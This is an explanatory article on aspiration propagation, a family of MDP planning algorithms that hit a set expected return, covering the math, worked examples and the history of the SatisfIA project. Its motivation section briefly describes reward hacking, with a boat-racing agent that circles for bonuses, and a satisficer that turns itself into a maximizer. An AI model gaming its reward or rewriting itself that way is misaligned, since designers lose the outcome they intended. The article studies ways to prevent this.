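# Aspiration propagation: algorithms that reach a target expected return in Markov decision processes

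## The task: a set expected return instead of the highest one

Aspiration propagation is a family of planning and learning methods for bringing an artificial agent's expected return to a given number. The expected return is the average total of some measured quantity over a run of decisions. Most work on sequential decisions has the agent maximize that average. In aspiration propagation, the target might be 21 apples or two degrees of cooling, and the agent can miss it by overshooting as well as by falling short. At each step, the agent compares the amount it still has to reach with what its actions can deliver. It then chooses randomly between two suitable actions, with probabilities that make the average meet the target, and carries an adjusted target into the next step. The methods date from 2023 and come mainly from SatisfIA, an AI safety project that the mathematician Jobst Heitzig leads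 at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

### States, actions and returns

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. A *state* s describes everything relevant about the present situation. In each state, the agent picks an *action* a and then moves to a next state s′ with *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. Each transition gives a numerical *reward* r(s, a, s′). An *episode* starts in an initial state s₀ and ends at a terminal state, and the *return* is the sum of the episode's rewards.

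Many versions of the model discount future rewards. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The planning work on aspirations leaves γ out, which suits an agent that has to bring home 21 apples, because a discounted sum would not equal the number of apples. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, also assume that there are finitely many states and that the agent can never come back to a state it has left. Including the time in each state's description and setting a deadline is enough to meet the second condition.

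A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. The choice may be random, so π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

The policy and the environment can both be random, so the same policy can produce different returns. The methods therefore work with the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. For example, suppose an orchard has two rows of trees. A day in the young row always yields 2 apples. A day in the old row yields 12 apples with probability ¼ and 4 apples otherwise, so its expected yield is ¼ · 12 + ¾ · 4 = 6, even though no single day there yields exactly 6 apples.

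Two functions keep track of expectations. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards for an agent that follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and follows π after that. Each follows from the other:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q^π(s, a)

Q^π(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V^π(s′) ]

These are the Bellman equations. V^π is 0 in a terminal state, so a planner that knows the transition probabilities can work backwards from there to the start. For a single day in the orchard, the action values are 6 for the old row and 2 for the young one. A policy that chooses the old row with probability p has the value 6p + 2(1 − p). If the episode lasts two days, both of the first day's action values increase by the policy's value at the start of the second day.

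### Three agents in one orchard

The task can now be written in one line. Given a number E, find a way of acting for which

V^π(s₀) = E.

Suppose the target expected return E is 5 apples over a one-day episode. If the agent collects 6 apples with probability p and 2 otherwise, it meets the target when 6p + 2(1 − p) = 5, so p = ¾.

| Agent | Goal | Probability of choosing the old row | Expected harvest |
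|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | as many apples as possible | 1 | 6 |
| Satisficer | at least 5 apples in expectation | anything from ¾ to 1 | 5 to 6 |
| Aspiring agent | 5 apples in expectation | ¾ | 5 |

A maximizer ignores the target of 5 apples, while a satisficer treats it only as a minimum. Herbert Simon brought the word "satisficing" into economics in 1956 for a decision maker who goes through the alternatives until one meets a set level. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, objects that a maximizer also passes this test. In the orchard, an agent that always heads for the old row expects 6 apples, which is at least 5. Stuart Armstrong sharpens the objection by arguing that a satisficer able to improve itself can very easily reach its level by turning itself into a maximizer. This wouldn't meet the aspiring agent's goal, at least in terms of expected return, because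 that goal requires an expected harvest of exactly 5 apples and a maximizer expects 6.

A maximizer never needs to randomize because, as Ding notes, every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one deterministic optimal policy. An aspiring agent often needs to, because it must match its target exactly. For example, neither row has an expected yield of 5, so the agent can reach that target only by mixing the two.

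### What "on average" leaves open

The aspiring agent in the orchard brings home 12 apples on 3 days in 16, 4 apples on 9 days in 16, and 2 apples on the remaining 4. The mean is 5, though the agent never brings home exactly 5 apples. Meeting the target in expectation constrains only the policy's average return, so the return in any single episode can be far from the target.

For some tasks that is perfectly acceptable. Picture a household that eats about 21 apples a week, likes to keep around 5 in reserve, and sends a robot butler shopping once a week. If x apples are left when the butler sets out, the household asks for

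E = 21 + (5 − x).

With 5 apples in the larder, the order is for 21. If the butler has a lucky trip and returns with 25, the stock rises to 30, falls to 9 over the week, and the next order is for 17. The new order corrects the four-apple error after a week, so the stock stays around 26 just after a trip and around 5 just before one. This correction depends on the x in the formula. If the household ordered 21 every time, the average purchase would still settle near 21, but each surplus or shortfall would stay in the larder and the stock would wander.

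An order that is right only on average can work for the household because the task recurs, apples keep, and the household can correct later orders. It also helps if the misses are small relative to the reserve. A butler who tosses a coin and buys either 42 apples or none meets an order for 21 exactly in expectation, but if he buys none, a household with 5 apples in stock is 16 short for the week. The condition V^π(s₀) = E allows this, so keeping the spread of returns small is a further aim on top of the basic task. Being right on average is also of little use to a caterer who needs 21 apples for one wedding.

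In one kind of single-shot task, the user cares about the expectation itself. If the reward is 1 for ending the episode in an acceptable state and 0 for everything else, the expected return is the probability of an acceptable ending. Setting E = 0.95 then means aiming for a 95 per cent chance of success. Few people would insist on exactly 95 per cent, so a range is a more natural target here than a single value.

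### Why anyone would want this

The main reason to set a target return is distrust of the reward, since designers have to express what they want as a number, and that number is usually an imperfect proxy. Reward hacking happens when an agent increases the number without doing what its designers meant. Dumas gives the example of a boat-racing game in which the trained agent went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. The harder an agent pushes up the reward, the more it stands to gain from gaps between the reward and what the designers want. The hope is that an agent with a moderate target would have less reason to look for these gaps, but how far that hope is justified is disputed.

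SatisfIA adopts a stronger working hypothesis, that no very capable system should be allowed to maximize any function of the state or history of the world. Its members doubt that anyone will be able to write down an objective that such a system could safely maximize, because people disagree about values, a formula that captured those values might be intractable, and it might be impossible to check that a system follows the formula. They ask readers to assume the hypothesis for the sake of argument.

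When a target is easier to reach than the maximum, the agent also tends to have several ways of reaching it, and SatisfIA aims to use that freedom for safer behaviour. In the two-row orchard the agent has no such freedom, because only p = ¾ meets the target. If there were a third row with an expected yield of 5, the agent could meet the target either by going there every day or by mixing the other two.

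Dima and colleagues mention a more practical reason for using a target, which applies even if the overall aim is to maximize. A planner may split a large problem into parts, with an upper level that decides how much each part should contribute. The component that handles one part, such as getting six apples from a merchant, then has a target to meet.

### From an internship to a planning algorithm

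The work began in 2023 with Clément Dumas's internship at the Potsdam Institute, supervised by Heitzig, in the final year of a bachelor's degree. According to Dumas's project page, *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, the internship produced a forum post, an academic report and an open code repository. Dumas started from reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates action values from experience, and changed standard algorithms to aim for a target expected return. The August 2023 report calls the result an "ℵ-satisficer", where the Hebrew letter aleph stands for the target. The forum post, published on 27 October, uses "ℵ-aspiring agent" instead, which avoids confusion with Simon's term.

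On 11 November 2023 Heitzig invited volunteers to continue the work at AI Safety Camp, a programme for part-time research teams, under the title "SatisfIA – AI that satisfies without overdoing it". The learned versions had run into trouble, which the team attributed more to the learning algorithms than to the aspiration-based policies it wanted to study. Heitzig soon switched to planning, where the agent starts with a model of its environment, and adapted existing optimal planning algorithms to work with aspirations, which went much better. By spring 2024 about a dozen people were working on the project a few hours a week.

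The basic planning algorithm and the proof that it meets its target appeared in a sequence of forum posts on 28 April 2024, when the team still described its work as exploratory and without clear conclusions. The paper by Dima and colleagues, including Heitzig and Joss Oliver, followed later that year, and they issued a slightly corrected version in February 2025. The paper extends the method from a single target number to several quantities at once, whose averages must fall within a convex set.

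Decision transformers, neural networks that predict which action fits a requested return, also try to make the expected return equal a particular value. SatisfIA names them as the closest known existing design. They learn to predict actions from data, while the planning algorithm computes its choices from a model, which lets its designers prove properties of the result.

### Aspirations and their notation

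SatisfIA's texts use "Delta" instead of "reward" for the number received at each step, and "Total" instead of "return" for the sum over an episode, because the quantity may be a global mean temperature or a client's body mass, and more of it is not necessarily better. The arithmetic is the same as for rewards and returns.

An *aspiration*, in the project's broad sense, is any goal that takes the form of constraints. The announcement for AI Safety Camp, *SatisfIA*, gives the example of 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80 °C, within ten minutes, for no more than a dollar's worth of resources, and with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. In the methods described here, an aspiration is more narrowly the expected return, or the interval of expected returns, that the agent is to reach *from now on*, so it changes as the episode proceeds.

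The *state aspiration* E(s) is the expected return the agent aims for on arriving in state s. The *action aspiration* E(s, a) is the expected return it would aim for if it took action a there. The user supplies E(s₀), and the algorithm computes the rest. In each state, it uses E(s) to set E(s, a) for each candidate action, then uses the chosen action's value to set E(s′) for the state that follows, repeating this until the end.

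The agent has to remember its current aspiration, so its behaviour can differ between two visits to the same state in different episodes. Dima and colleagues therefore let policies have memory, though they point out that some policy without memory can achieve any expected return that a policy with memory can. Remembering the aspiration lets the agent find the right action probabilities one step at a time, with little computation. This works only if each aspiration E(s) lies between the lowest and highest expected returns that the agent can still obtain from s.

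## Which expected returns can be reached

Before the agent takes its first step, the planner calculates the lowest and highest expected returns obtainable from each state and from each action in that state. This calculation uses only the model of the environment, not the user's target, so the planner can do it once and reuse the results for different targets, such as an order of 21 apples one week and 17 the next.

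### Two recursions

Let V^max(s) be the highest expected return obtainable from state s, and Q^max(s, a) the highest obtainable after taking action a there. They satisfy Bellman equations like those for a fixed policy, except that a maximum takes the place of the average over the policy's actions:

V^max(s) = maxₐ Q^max(s, a)

Q^max(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V^max(s′) ]

The lowest expected returns have their own pair of equations:

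V^min(s) = minₐ Q^min(s, a)

Q^min(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V^min(s′) ]

Both V^max and V^min are 0 in a terminal state. Grand-Clément (2026) remarks in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the average of a quantity is minus the average of its negative, so a planner that can maximize can also compute V^min by negating every reward, maximizing as usual, and negating the result.

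Q^min(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then minimizes the return until the end, and Q^max(s, a) is the expected return if it maximizes the return instead. The action's *feasibility interval* is [Q^min(s, a), Q^max(s, a)], and the state's is [V^min(s), V^max(s)].

In an environment without cycles, the planner can solve all four equations by backward induction. It gives every terminal state the interval [0, 0]. It then finds a state whose possible successors all have intervals, computes the intervals of that state's actions and then of the state itself, and repeats this until s₀ has an interval. Such a state always exists, because if every unsolved state had an unsolved successor, one could move from one to the next forever, which is impossible with finitely many states and no cycles.

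*Topological Value Iteration Algorithms* (Dai, Mausam and colleagues, 2014) cites a theorem by Bertsekas that in an environment without cycles, a planner has to update each state only once if it takes the states in the right order. If two states can each lead to the other, their values depend on each other, and the planner generally has to keep updating both until the values converge.

### The apple-shopping environment

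The robot butler's weekly trip is a small enough example to work through by hand. The butler starts at home and can walk, take the bus or stay at home all day. If it walks, it always reaches the market. If it takes the bus, it reaches the market with probability 2/3, and otherwise arrives after closing time and returns with nothing. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples, and the episode ends. The reward is the number of apples bought.

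Backward induction starts with the end of the day, then deals with the market, and finally with home:

| State or action | Lowest expected return | Highest expected return | Feasibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the day | 0 | 0 | [0, 0] |
| Market: buy 3 | 3 | 3 | [3, 3] |
| Market: buy 6 | 6 | 6 | [6, 6] |
| Market (state) | min(3, 6) = 3 | max(3, 6) = 6 | [3, 6] |
| Home: walk | 3 | 6 | [3, 6] |
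| Home: bus | ⅔ · 3 + ⅓ · 0 = 2 | ⅔ · 6 + ⅓ · 0 = 4 | [2, 4] |
| Home: stay | 0 | 0 | [0, 0] |
| Home (state) | min(3, 2, 0) = 0 | max(6, 4, 0) = 6 | [0, 6] |

The interval for home contains values that no single action can reach. Staying gives 0 and the bus gives at least 2, so neither gives an expected return of 1. The butler can still average one apple if it tosses a coin each morning, stays home on heads, and on tails takes the bus and buys three apples if it gets there. Dima and colleagues define the feasible values in a state to include the expected returns of all mixtures of actions as well as those of single actions, so the feasible values form an interval without gaps.

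### The reachability lemma

If the model of the environment is correct, a policy with V^π(s₀) = E exists if and only if

V^min(s₀) ≤ E ≤ V^max(s₀).

The "only if" part requires showing that no policy can get outside the interval, even if it uses memory and randomness. This holds in a terminal state, where every policy gets 0. Now suppose that no policy can get more than V^max(s′) from any successor s′ of a state s. Whatever the agent remembers, taking action a in s then gives it at most Q^max(s, a) in expectation, which is at most V^max(s). If it chooses randomly among several actions, its expected return is an average of these values, so it is also at most V^max(s). Working backwards extends this bound to s₀. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the lower bound.

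The "if" part takes one toss of a biased coin. Before the first step, the agent computes

p = (E − V^min(s₀)) / (V^max(s₀) − V^min(s₀)).

To reach a target expected return E between V^min(s₀) and V^max(s₀), the agent can follow a maximizing policy for the whole episode with probability p = (E − V^min(s₀)) / (V^max(s₀) − V^min(s₀)), and a minimizing policy otherwise. Its expected return is then p · V^max(s₀) + (1 − p) · V^min(s₀), which equals E. If V^min(s₀) = V^max(s₀), the formula for p divides by zero, but every policy has the same expected return, so the agent can follow any of them.

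For a target of 2.5 apples, p = 2.5/6 = 5/12. The butler walks to the market and buys six apples on 5 days in 12 and stays at home on the other 7, so it averages 5/12 · 6 = 2.5 apples a day.

The lemma also lets the planner reject an impossible order before the butler leaves the house. An order for 21 apples is outside [0, 6], so no policy in this environment can meet it. An order for exactly 6 is feasible, but only a maximizing policy can meet it, so a target at the top of the interval turns the aspiring agent into a maximizer.

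Dima and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the reachable values are exactly the weighted averages of the expected returns of deterministic policies without memory. In the shopping environment, these policies have expected returns of 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the butler can meet those five targets without randomness but must randomize to meet any other reachable target. With a single quantity, the smallest and largest of these values determine which targets are reachable. If the user cares about both apples and money, each policy gives a point in a plane, the reachable set is the smallest convex polygon containing these points, and the butler may have to choose randomly among three policies instead of two.

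### Why not just toss the coin?

The coin toss proves the lemma, but it is a poor way to act. Each day the butler either fully maximizes or fully minimizes, and the target only determines how often it does each. Despite its moderate target, the butler still maximizes a possibly bad proxy on 5 days in 12. The consequences could be far worse with a quantity such as global mean temperature, where the same procedure could choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

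The results also have the largest possible variance for an average of 2.5 apples, because a trip always yields between 0 and 6 apples and this policy brings home either 0 or 6. The bus is never used, even though its interval [2, 4] contains the target.

In a second scheme, the agent randomizes in every state, taking the action with the highest Q^max with some fixed probability q and the action with the lowest Q^min otherwise. The expected return varies continuously with q, from V^min(s₀) at q = 0 to V^max(s₀) at q = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem some q gives exactly E.

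Finding that q is awkward. In the shopping environment, the butler walks with probability q and otherwise stays at home. If it reaches the market, it buys six apples with probability q and three otherwise. Its expected return is

q · [ 6q + 3(1 − q) ] = 3q + 3q².

For a target of 2.5, q is about 0.54. The coin-toss probability of 5/12 would give only about 1.77 apples, because the butler now has to be lucky twice to bring home six. With two decisions the equation is quadratic, and each further decision can raise its degree by one, so in general there is no formula for q in a long episode. A planner with a small model could still approximate q by trial and error, but every guess would require another pass through the model, and a new target would require a new search.

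A related scheme caused similar problems in the first learning experiments. The forum post from Dumas's internship, *aspiration based q learning*, describes agents that keep the same relative aspiration λ at every step, so that the average value of the chosen action lies a fraction λ of the way from the lowest available action value to the highest. In one of its examples, the agent reaches a rewarding state with probability λ and collects 20λ there on average, so its expected return is 20λ². Setting λ to one half gives 5, a quarter of the maximum. In another example, an agent with a target of 2 could reach it every time by choosing a high-value action in the first step and a low-value one in the second. With a fixed λ, it must instead choose randomly in both steps and gets 2 only on average.

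Even with the right q, every action in the second scheme is an extreme one, so the butler still never takes the bus. Over a long episode the highs and lows may partly cancel in the return, but the agent keeps switching between pushing the quantity up and pushing it down. Its behaviour may well be harder to predict than that of an agent that settles on one policy at the start. The basic algorithm avoids much of this by calculating a new mixing probability at each step, which allows actions in the middle of the range.

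### What the preparation costs

The planner runs one recursion for the upper ends of the intervals and one for the lower ends. Each recursion adds up one term for every triple of a state, an action and a possible successor, so the work grows in proportion to the number of triples, as Dima and colleagues state for their own algorithm. The shopping environment has six triples: two for the bus, and one each for walking, staying and the two purchases.

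In the worst case, every action can lead from any state to any other, so with |S| states and |A| actions there are |S|² · |A| triples of state, action and next state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives this as the order of the computation needed for each time step of a planning problem with a deadline. Checking policies one by one takes far more computation. An environment with 20 states and three actions in each has at most 1,200 triples but about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, SatisfIA's introductory forum post, *aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, makes recursion of this kind one of the project's working hypotheses.

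When the target covers d quantities instead of one, Dima and colleagues replace the maximizing and minimizing policies with d + 1 reference policies, chosen so that a point in the target set is a weighted average of their expected returns. They find these policies by trial, and each trial takes a backward pass through the model. They could not prove a limit on the number of trials, so they ran 1,000 simulations for each d from 1 to 8, in random environments with ten time steps, two actions per state and two possible successors per action. The average number of trials stayed below 2d + 1 for every d. This supports their conjecture that the computation required grows only linearly with d, at least in environments as well behaved as these.

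After the preparation, acting takes little computation. The amount needed at each step grows with the number of actions but does not depend on the number of states in the model.

In large environments, the number of states is itself a problem. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* notes that n yes-or-no features can describe 2ⁿ different states, so 30 features allow more than a billion. Adding the time to the state's description to remove cycles can multiply that number by the length of the episode. In *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) give polynomial running time results for planning in general that assume a complete table of transition probabilities. They conclude that large problems need methods that exploit the structure of the environment.

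Some shortcuts that help maximizers are less useful here. A planner can safely ignore states that the agent cannot reach from s₀, and Dai and colleagues do this in their implementation. In many problems, they gain much more by discarding actions once they can show that those actions are not optimal, but an aspiring agent may want such an action. For example, the bus is neither the best nor the worst choice for the butler, so a search for the two ends of home's interval could discard it early, even though it is a natural candidate when the target is 2.5.

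SatisfIA's main answer is to keep each model small. The project assumes that the agent plans with a model made for the task, which can be much simpler than its general world model. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* sketches how a system might split a complex task into levels of subtasks. Dima and colleagues also suggest estimating the reference values by reinforcement learning where the full recursion is infeasible. The ends of the intervals are then estimates too, and if the estimate of V^max(s₀) is too high, the agent may accept a target that no policy can meet.

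## One decision step of the basic algorithm

Once the planner has computed the feasibility intervals, the basic algorithm repeats five operations in every state. The agent works out an aspiration for each action, picks two candidate actions, computes a mixing probability, executes one of the two actions, and derives an aspiration for the next state. The agent needs the stored ends of the intervals and its current state aspiration E(s), which must be feasible, for these operations.

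### Choosing an action

The agent first asks what it would aim for if it took action a. Ideally the answer is E(s) itself, but the action may not allow that, so the agent clips E(s), which means moving it to the nearest point of the action's feasibility interval:

E(s, a) = min( max( E(s), Q^min(s, a) ), Q^max(s, a) )

If the interval contains E(s), the action aspiration equals the state aspiration. If the whole interval lies above E(s), the action aspiration is Q^min(s, a), and if the whole interval lies below, it is Q^max(s, a). This clipping changes the aspiration as little as possible, which helps limit variation in the return, because the return depends more on the random choice between the two candidates when their aspirations are far apart.

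The agent then picks a lower action a⁻, with E(s, a⁻) ≤ E(s), and a higher action a⁺, with E(s, a⁺) ≥ E(s). Such a pair exists whenever E(s) is feasible. V^max(s) is the largest of the Q^max values, so some action has Q^max(s, a) = V^max(s). Since E(s) is at most V^max(s), clipping cannot lower the aspiration for that action, so it can serve as the higher action. By the same reasoning, an action with Q^min(s, a) = V^min(s) can serve as the lower one. If the target were 7 apples, which is not feasible, every action would have an aspiration of 6 or less, and the butler would have no higher action to pick.

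An action whose interval contains E(s) can fill both roles, and every action can fill at least one, so the algorithm doesn't exclude any action in advance. Dima and colleagues therefore let their agent pick one action from the whole set by any procedure its designers like. When there is only one quantity, the agent then mixes in as much of a counteracting action as it needs. The stricter 2023 forerunner in *aspiration based q learning* mixed the nearest action above the desired value with the nearest one below if no action had exactly that value.

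The probability of taking the higher action is the relative position of the state aspiration between the two action aspirations:

p = (E(s) − E(s, a⁻)) / (E(s, a⁺) − E(s, a⁻))

The agent takes a⁺ with probability p and a⁻ otherwise, so the expected action aspiration is (1 − p) · E(s, a⁻) + p · E(s, a⁺) = E(s). For example, if E(s, a⁻) is 2 below E(s) and E(s, a⁺) is 1 above it, the agent takes a⁺ twice as often as a⁻. The reachability lemma uses the same formula for p to mix two policies for the whole episode, whereas here the agent mixes two actions for a single step. If both action aspirations equal E(s), the formula for p gives 0/0. Any probability works in that case, and the algorithm uses ½.

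### Passing the aspiration on

After executing the action, the agent observes the next state s′ and needs an aspiration for it. It computes the relative position of the action aspiration in the action's feasibility interval, and takes the point at the same relative position in the next state's interval:

λ = (E(s, a) − Q^min(s, a)) / (Q^max(s, a) − Q^min(s, a))

E(s′) = V^min(s′) + λ · (V^max(s′) − V^min(s′))

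Because λ lies between 0 and 1, this rescaling step always puts E(s′) in the next state's interval, so the next step again begins with a feasible aspiration. If the action's interval is a single point, the formula for λ gives 0/0. Every state that can follow then also has a single point as its interval, so the value of λ makes no difference, and the algorithm again uses ½.

Clipping could not replace rescaling here because, as Dima and colleagues point out, the agent sets the probabilities of its own actions but the environment fixes the probabilities of the next states. When the agent clips an aspiration upwards for one action, it can compensate by taking that action less often. It cannot change how likely the bus is to be late, so the aspirations for the possible next states must average out correctly under the environment's probabilities, which rescaling ensures.

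In pseudocode, a whole episode looks like this:

```
relpos(x, y, z) = (y − x) / (z − x), or 1/2 if x = z

given: initial state s, feasible aspiration E
while s is not terminal:
    for each action a:
        A[a] ← min(max(E, Qmin(s,a)), Qmax(s,a))
    pick a_low with A[a_low] ≤ E and a_high with A[a_high] ≥ E
    p ← relpos(A[a_low], E, A[a_high])
    a ← a_high with probability p, otherwise a_low
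    λ ← relpos(Qmin(s,a), A[a], Qmax(s,a))
    execute a and set s to the state that follows
    E ← Vmin(s) + λ · (Vmax(s) − Vmin(s))
```

The rescaling step also goes back to the 2023 internship. The first version in *aspiration based q learning* had to learn three functions at once: the two ends of each action's interval and the value the action would have under the agent's own behaviour. Dumas realized only at the end of the internship that clipping the aspiration to the interval gives this value, and the 2024 algorithm builds on this.

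### The butler with a target of 2.5

When the apple-shopping butler sets out from home with a target of 2.5 or 3.5 apples, clipping gives these action aspirations:

| Action | Feasibility interval | Action aspiration, target 2.5 | Action aspiration, target 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | [3, 6] | 3 | 3.5 |
| Bus | [2, 4] | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Stay | [0, 0] | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that the target is 2.5 and the butler picks "stay" as the lower action and "walk" as the higher one. Then

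p = (2.5 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 5/6.

The butler could roll a die and stay at home on a one. On any other roll it walks to the market, and since its action aspiration of 3 is at the bottom of the interval [3, 6], λ is 0. The market's interval is also [3, 6], so the butler arrives with an aspiration of 3, which buying three apples meets exactly. Even if the butler picks "buy 6" as its higher action, the formula gives p = 0, and it buys three. It brings home three apples on 5 days in 6, an average of 2.5 a day.

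In this run, neither candidate's interval contains the target. When this happens, the higher action's interval lies entirely above the state aspiration, so clipping sets the action aspiration to the lowest value the action allows. If the agent takes that action, it has to minimize for the rest of the episode, because a λ of 0 gives the next state an aspiration of V^min(s′), which the agent can meet only with an action that attains this minimum, and the same applies in every later state. If the agent takes the lower action, λ is 1 and it maximizes from then on, although a butler who stays at home has nothing left to maximize.

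The basic algorithm can therefore still produce the extreme behaviour that its designers want to avoid. In the butler example, the worst result is that the butler buys one pack of apples instead of two. *Aspiration based q learning* already includes one remedy, which is to compute the ends of the intervals from two more moderate policies instead of the minimizing and maximizing ones. An agent that ends up at the edge of an interval then follows one of the moderate policies. However, the intervals are narrower, so the agent can accept fewer targets.

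With the same target of 2.5, the butler could also have picked "stay" as the lower action and "bus" as the higher one. The action aspiration for the bus equals the target, so

p = (2.5 − 0) / (2.5 − 0) = 1,

and the butler takes the bus for certain. For the rescaling step, 2.5 lies a quarter of the way along the bus's interval [2, 4]:

λ = (2.5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 1/4.

If the bus arrives after closing time, the butler's new aspiration is 0, the only value left. If it arrives in time, the new aspiration is 3 + 1/4 · (6 − 3) = 3.75. It is higher than the original target because the bus reaches the market on only two days in three, and the butler has to make up on those days for the days when it gets nothing. At the market, neither purchase gives exactly 3.75 apples, so the butler mixes them with

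p = (3.75 − 3) / (6 − 3) = 1/4.

The agent buys six apples a quarter of the time and three otherwise. Over many trips by bus, it comes home with no apples on a third of the trips, three on half of them and six on the remaining sixth, for an average of 2.5 apples per trip.

When exactly one candidate's interval contains the state aspiration, the agent always takes that candidate, whatever the other one is. For a target of 2.5, the algorithm allows four pairs. Three of them include the bus, and the butler takes the bus in all three. It rolls the die only when the pair is "stay" and "walk".

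### The butler with a target of 3.5

A target of 3.5 lies in the intervals of both "walk" and "bus". If the butler picks these two as candidates, both action aspirations are 3.5, the formula for p gives 0/0, and the butler tosses a fair coin. Any other probability would also work, including 0 or 1, because each action can reach the target on its own. This holds whenever both candidates' intervals contain the state aspiration.

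The butler's choice at the market depends on how it got there. If it walked, λ = (3.5 − 3) / 3 = 1/6, its aspiration is still 3.5, and it buys six apples with probability 1/6. If it took the bus, λ = (3.5 − 2) / 2 = 3/4, its aspiration is 3 + 3/4 · 3 = 5.25, and it buys six with probability 3/4. Both routes average 3.5 apples, since the average for the bus is ⅔ · 5.25 = 3.5.

### Why the reward does not appear

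The update does not include the reward r(s, a, s′), so an agent collecting apples towards a target does not explicitly subtract each apple as it comes in. The tables account for the reward instead. Q^min(s, a) and Q^max(s, a) include the average reward for the coming transition, while V^min(s′) and V^max(s′) count only the rewards after it. Moving the aspiration from the action's interval to the next state's therefore takes the place of the subtraction.

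If the action always leads to the same next state, the result is the same as subtraction. Both ends of the action's interval are then r higher than the corresponding ends of the next state's interval. The intervals have the same width, so keeping the relative position means subtracting r:

E(s′) = E(s, a) − r(s, a, s′)

SatisfIA has an example in which the agent has a week to come home with 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. If it harvests six on the first day, the interval for that action is [−30, 42], and λ = (14 + 30) / 72 = 44/72. The interval for the remaining six days is [−36, 36], so the new aspiration is −36 + 44/72 · 72 = 8, which is the original target of 14 minus the six apples already harvested.

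The two rules give different targets when chance decides the next state. A bus ride yields no apples in itself, so the subtraction rule, which *aspiration based q learning* calls a "hard update", would leave the butler's target at 2.5 whether or not the bus was late. The butler can't meet that target in either state, because it can get only 0 after closing time and has to buy at least 3 at the market. Rescaling sets the target to 0 after closing time and 3.75 at the market.

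A drawback of rescaling is that the agent doesn't correct for its luck. Suppose the agent in the two-row orchard has two days to collect 10 apples in expectation and spends the first in the old row, which yields either 12 apples or 4. The interval for that action is [8, 12], so λ is ½. The interval for the second day is [2, 6], so the new aspiration is 4 whatever happened on the first day. The expected total is 10, as required, but an agent that already has 12 apples still aims to collect 4 more on average.

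### What the agent has to remember

The market is the same state however the butler got there, so the butler cannot tell from the state alone how many apples to buy. In the runs above, it arrived with aspirations of 3, 3.75, 3.5 and 5.25. It therefore has to remember its aspiration. In the version by Dima and colleagues, the agent stores the state it is leaving, the action it has chosen and the action aspiration, and it computes the new state aspiration from these when it observes the next state.

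A policy without memory can give the same average, but it is harder to find. For example, the butler with a target of 3.5 tosses a fair coin between walking and taking the bus, and reaches the market on foot on half of all days and by bus on a third of them. A butler that forgot how it arrived could buy six apples with probability 0.4. It would average 4.2 apples per visit, or 3.5 a day, since it reaches the market on 5 days in 6. The probability of 0.4 is the average of 1/6 and 3/4, weighted by how often the butler arrives on foot and by bus. To calculate such weights in a large environment, the planner would have to work out in advance how often the agent reaches each state with each aspiration.

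Other planning methods also store a number alongside the state. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the policy takes the current cost budget as an input and returns each action with a budget for the next step. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), the agent keeps a "stock", which is an initial amount plus the rewards collected so far, scaled for discounting. Without discounting, a stock that starts at −E is the subtraction rule's aspiration with the sign reversed. The basic algorithm's aspiration is more like the budget, because the agent allots it in advance rather than calculating it from the rewards it has received.

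### What a step costs

Clipping takes two comparisons for each action, and the agent can record in the same pass whether the action qualifies as lower, higher or both. Computing p, λ and E(s′) then takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so the work per step grows linearly with the number of actions. It does not depend on the number of possible next states. Each next state's aspiration can be computed without the others, so, as Dima and colleagues note, the agent can wait to see which state occurs and compute only that aspiration.

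The agent has to set each action's aspiration without looking at the other actions, so that computation grows only linearly with the number of actions. With 100 actions, a rule that examined every pair would have to check 4,950 pairs, and one that examined every subset would have to check about 10³⁰ subsets. The SatisfIA team considers this too much computation for an algorithm that has to remain usable with many actions.

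When the target covers d quantities, the algorithm has to fit one region into another instead of clipping a number to an interval. Dima and colleagues do this by linear programming. The computation still grows linearly with the number of actions. When the target region is a simplex (a triangle for two quantities, a tetrahedron for three), their upper bound on the computation per step grows as the fourth power of d.

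## Why the expected return is exact, and when it is not

With a target of 2.5 apples, the butler averaged exactly 2.5 both when it mixed staying with walking and when it took the bus. The theorem that SatisfIA published with the basic algorithm shows that this was not a lucky choice of numbers:

If the planner's transition probabilities and average rewards are correct and V^min(s₀) ≤ E(s₀) ≤ V^max(s₀), an agent that follows the basic algorithm has an expected return of exactly E(s₀).

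As before, the environment has finitely many states and no cycles, and the agent can see which state it is in. The agent can pick its lower and higher actions by any method, such as drawing them at random or applying a safety rule, and it can change methods halfway through an episode.

### The proof

Dumas proved the result for an earlier version of the algorithm under two conditions. The aspirations must be feasible, meaning that the agent can still meet them, and consistent, meaning that each aspiration equals the expected sum of the next reward and the next aspiration.

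The first aspiration is feasible by assumption, and clipping and rescaling keep every later aspiration inside its feasible interval. The agent can therefore always find a lower and a higher action, and p and λ always lie between 0 and 1.

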